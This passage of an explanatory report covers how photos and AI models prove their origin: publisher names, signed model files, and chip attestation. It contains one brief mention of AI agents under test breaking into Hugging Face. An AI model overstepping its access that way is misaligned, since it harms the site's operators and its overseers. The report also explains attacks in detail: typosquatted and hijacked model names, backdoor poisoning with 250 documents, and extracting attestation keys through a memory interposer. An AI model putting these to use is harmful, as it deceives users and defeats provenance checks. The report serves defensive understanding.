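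However, a legitimate copy also fails the hash test if a website has resized it. Young and colleagues would show the public only high-confidence results and keep uncertain ones like this for investigators.

### What the law requires, and what happens in practice

China already requires AI services to label synthetic media and forbids removing the labels. South Korea has required AI companies to disclose realistic synthetic media since January 2026. According to a timetable Young and colleagues gave that month, the European Union and California would require AI companies to mark their output from August 2026. From January 2027, California would also require large online platforms to look for standard provenance data and show it to users, and from 2028 it would require new cameras to offer such data.

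California law calls for the marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues consider that goal unachievable today. They also warn that platforms may display older kinds of photo data, which are unsigned and which anyone can edit. The state also requires AI companies to offer a public detection tool, which attackers could use to study a watermark.

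Researchers forged the Nikon pictures, altered the dates and copied the watermarks as demonstrations. Horshack found the Nikon flaw within days, while the service was still in trial and few people could have relied on it, so heavy reliance did not prompt that attack. The demonstrations do not show how often criminals or governments forge these signals, which is hard to measure because a successful forgery would pass as a real photo.

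People have already exploited the doubt that AI creates, without having to forge anything. Young and colleagues, citing reporting from Iran, describe how people use the results of AI-detection tools to dismiss authentic material. These tools usually look for traces of AI generation in the picture itself and don't need a credential or watermark. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that such a result may be a reason to examine a picture more closely but is far too weak to support a public accusation.

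## Proof of where an AI model came from

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Someone who doubts a photo can at least look at what it shows, but nobody can tell by reading a model's weights who produced them or how the model will behave. A user may therefore want outside proof of three things, each with its own signal.

| Question | Signal | Who vouches for it | What it leaves open |
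|---|---|---|---|
| Who published these weights? | Account name or badge on a download site | The site | Whether the same people still control the account |
| Has anyone altered them? | Signed model files | The publisher | Whether the publisher is honest and careful |
| Is this the model answering me? | Attestation, a chip's signed statement of what it is running | The chip's maker | Whether somebody has extracted the chip's key |

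### Publisher names

A model's name on Hugging Face, such as EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B, starts with the publisher's account name. A developer usually puts the full name in a program, which then downloads the model automatically. Hugging Face also shows a verified badge beside some organisations, but a program that downloads by name doesn't check for the badge.

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin passed off an altered AI model as the work of the research group EleutherAI in 2023. They edited a single fact in one of the group's models so that it would answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". On a standard test of toxic language, the original and the altered model differed by only 0.1% in accuracy. The test was unlikely to catch the change because it has no questions about the moon, but no site can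 test every fact a model might get wrong. Hugging Face disabled the account's copy after the two announced what they had done. Their company was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from, so they had a commercial interest in the demonstration.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes a way to take over a publisher's correct name, which leaves no misspelling for users to notice. When a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, the name became available again, and anyone could register it and upload a different model at the old address. If the publisher had deleted its models, programs that used them would stop working, and their owners would notice. But if it had first transferred the models to another account, Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address, and the programs kept working. Once an attacker registered the old name, the redirect stopped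 and the same programs downloaded the attacker's model.

Cloud companies passed the problem on to their own customers. Google's Vertex AI service lists Hugging Face models and puts a green check mark beside those Google has verified will run on it. Saraf and Balassiano found check marks on models whose publishers' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model with hidden code, which gave them access to the machine that ran it. The same attack worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Thousands of open-source projects also referred to names that anyone could claim. The check mark correctly showed that a model would run, but a customer could easily have taken it to mean that Google had vetted the publisher.

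These were demonstrations, and the two researchers removed their code afterwards. Criminals have used the simpler method. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes people registering the names of known organisations on Hugging Face, a trick long familiar from software libraries such as PyPI. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a repository of that name copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word. Its instructions included running a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The part of the script that fetched the malware was named as if it checked the files' integrity.

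The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims, which nobody seems to have published. The apparent inflation suggests that the attackers expected people to treat popularity as a sign of safety, as they do a high place on a leaderboard. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly identical malicious code under another account, some of them named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

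Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer reported it, just as it had disabled the altered EleutherAI model. Removing a model after a report protects only later visitors. For abandoned names, the documented fix came from Google, which began scanning daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and now blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano had also reported the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

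Developers can protect themselves by specifying a model's exact version as well as its name. The version identifier is a hash, so an attacker who takes over the name can't substitute different files under the same identifier. This helps only developers whose first copy was genuine.

### Signed model files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025. It works much like a Content Credential:

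1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including settings and code, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest, either with its own long-term key or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online account and records it in a public transparency log.
3. The user's computer recomputes the hashes and checks that the signature comes from the publisher the user expected.

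A publisher could post the hashes beside the model, but an intruder who controlled the account or the site could replace both. This is a real risk, as AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An intruder there could not produce the publisher's signature without also getting the publisher's key or signing account.

The last step needs the most care. PoisonGPT could have carried a valid signature under the name EleuterAI. Checking only that the signature was valid would not have shown a user that the name was missing the "h" in EleutherAI.

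Few people seem to rely on model signatures so far. The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but there appears to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face. The usual command for loading a model from Hugging Face requires only the model's name, so an impostor can leave out the signature without arousing suspicion, as a forger can with photos.

Signatures also fit poorly with how people share models. Many users download a version that someone else has compressed to run on a smaller computer or retrained for a particular task. In figures Suri and colleagues collected in May 2025, such derivatives made up about 38% of the month's downloads of text-generation models on Hugging Face. One modified model, Dolphin, had nearly 1.5 million downloads in a month with no institution behind it. Compressing a model changes every weight file, so the original developer's signature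 no longer matches. The person who compressed it can sign the new files, but the user then has to trust that person too.

Even a valid signature from a famous developer protects a model only against changes made after signing. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, quoted by de Vries, planted hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding just 250 malicious documents to the training data. A developer who unknowingly collected such documents from the web would sign the resulting model, and every signature check would pass. The checks would also pass if a dishonest developer had added the documents on purpose.

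Publishing the training data and code doesn't fully solve this, because an outsider can't repeat the training and compare the results. Huynh and Hardouin point out that small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to get identical weights from two training runs, and that a large model would often cost too much to retrain anyway. They proposed having secure hardware certify which data and code produced a model. That would rule out a later edit like theirs, but the certified data could still contain the 250 documents.

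### How a chip vouches for what it runs

People who use a model over the internet have no files to check. The provider could be running a cheaper model than it advertises, or reading prompts it promised to keep private. Meta ranked high on Arena with a different model from the one it released, which shows that a substitution can matter even when nobody breaks in.

Attestation is meant to let users check a model remotely. It depends on a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so even the computer's owner can't read it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA offer versions for data centres. The check has several steps and, like a browser's check of a website's certificate, ends at a root key that the user's software already trusts.

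1. The maker builds a secret into each processor and certifies a signing key that belongs to that chip.
2. When the protected environment starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads.
3. On request, the processor signs a report containing this hash and the version of its own internal software, known as firmware.
4. The graphics chip that runs the AI model supplies a separate report. NVIDIA runs an online service that checks these reports.
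5. The user's software follows the signatures back to the chip makers, compares the hash with the one it expects, and only then sends any private data.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this combination of an Intel report and an NVIDIA report, which together protect the prompts, the answers and the weights. The hash in the report covers the software loaded at the start, so to identify the model, that software must check the weights against a published hash. Someone must also have examined the software, because a chip will attest even to a program that leaks every prompt.

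### A key for less than $1,000

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted these signing keys from Intel machines that Intel's status check rated as fully up to date. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes how they placed a small circuit between a memory module and its socket to record everything passing between the memory and the processor. They built the setup for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, although an earlier estimate for such a setup was about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, repeats a description of the attack as taking three minutes.

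The recorded data are encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, which means that the same value written to the same place always looks the same. This is enough to give away a key. An Intel signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

s = (z + r × d) ÷ k

Here z is a hash of the message, d is the private key, and k is a secret number used only once. (All the arithmetic is modulo a known number.) To compute a signature, the processor first writes a table to memory, then reads one entry for every few bits of k. The attacker notes how each entry looks in encrypted form when the processor writes it. When the same pattern appears again, the attacker knows which entry the processor has read, and so learns those bits. With all of k, the private key follows:

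d = (s × k − z) ÷ r

The researchers needed only a single signature to extract a machine's signing key. With that key, they could sign false reports on any computer, including one with no protection. They could also pass off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own. They used these methods to run AI programs on unprotected hardware while the checks reported that everything was secure. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted other signing keys from inside a protected environment.

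Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA's position is less clear. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists stopping leaks through devices attached to memory as a goal, under "basic physical attacks", but excludes "sophisticated" attacks. An attack that uses a device a hobbyist can solder at home is hard to classify as sophisticated.

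The makers have some reason to treat physical attacks as outside their threat model. They designed these chips for data centres with guards and locked cages, and a large cloud company would risk its business by tampering with customers' machines. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. But in December 2025, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for a different physical attack, even though AMD also considered that one outside its threat model.

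### Why one extracted key matters to everyone

Leaving physical attacks out of scope is a problem because a customer's machine may be safe in its locked cage while the report he receives comes from somewhere else. The signature shows that a genuine chip's key signed the report, but not where the chip is. An attacker can buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and use it to sign reports for as many imaginary machines as he likes, all without breaking into a data centre. If a verifier accepts reports from any of a million genuine chips, the key from one of them is enough to deceive it. Browsers had the same weakness with certificate authorities in 2011.

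The attacker still has to get people to connect to him, so the most likely culprit is a dishonest provider, or somebody who can redirect a provider's traffic. Chip makers can also revoke one chip's key without affecting the rest, but they first have to learn of the theft. A customer who sees a single report can't tell that the same key is signing for a hundred other machines, though customers could discover this by comparing reports.

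Some networks make the problem worse by sharing secrets between computers. Secret Network, a blockchain system that Chuang and colleagues valued at $57 million, kept the same master key inside the protected environment of every computer on the network. The researchers extracted one computer's private key and used it to obtain the master key. After their disclosure, several blockchain projects began checking that a machine is in a known data centre, or accepting only chips on an approved list. Either rule reduces the number of chips an attacker can use, but users then have to trust whoever keeps the list.

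In 2026 researchers forged AMD reports without touching the hardware, so the debate about physical access is now less decisive. Tom's Hardware covered an attack from ETH Zurich that let a malicious cloud company forge the reports. AMD released patches for three generations of chips in April. The following month, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, described an attack on AMD's older Milan processors that undermines the usual fix, installing an update.

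AMD had designed these processors so that a flaw in old firmware would not expose the keys of newer versions. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret seed and hashes it 255 − v times to get the secret for firmware version v, so version 10 takes 245 hashes and version 12 takes 243. Someone who steals the secret for version 10 would have to reverse two hashes to reach version 12, which is infeasible. Shen and Qin exploited a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code, which loads the firmware. This let them run their own code on the chip and recover the seed. With it, they could compute the secret for every version, past or future, and forge a report that the machine had the latest update. The attack requires only the kind of control that a server's operator already has, which attestation is supposed to protect against.

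### Have attacks followed reliance?

Most people who download models rely on names. Thousands of projects and two of the largest cloud services fetched models by name without checking a signature. Businesses rely heavily on trusted execution environments, which Ars Technica found in "virtually every cloud service", as quoted in Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. But businesses mainly use them to keep data private, and probably few users of AI services check an attestation to find out which model is answering.

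The known crimes fit that order. Criminals have impersonated publishers on Hugging Face, while the published attacks on attestation all come from researchers, and there seem to be no publicly known attacks on OpenSSF's signatures. But differences in expense and difficulty would produce the same order. Registering a false name is free and takes minutes, while extracting a key takes a server, a soldering iron and considerable skill. A fake repository is also easier to detect, because anyone can find it, while a forged attestation looks exactly like a real one.

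The 2026 malware shows that names on Hugging Face have become worth faking, but not that criminals are interested in changing how models behave. The thieves wanted passwords and used a model's name as bait, as others have done with ordinary software. Nothing in HiddenLayer's account suggests that they altered a model's weights, and the poisoned models described here are all demonstrations.

Blockchain networks would be a better place to look for criminal attacks on attestation. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, processes millions of dollars a month and relies on Intel's reports to stop its operators from cheating. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator with an extracted key could see other people's trades in advance and profit from them undetected.
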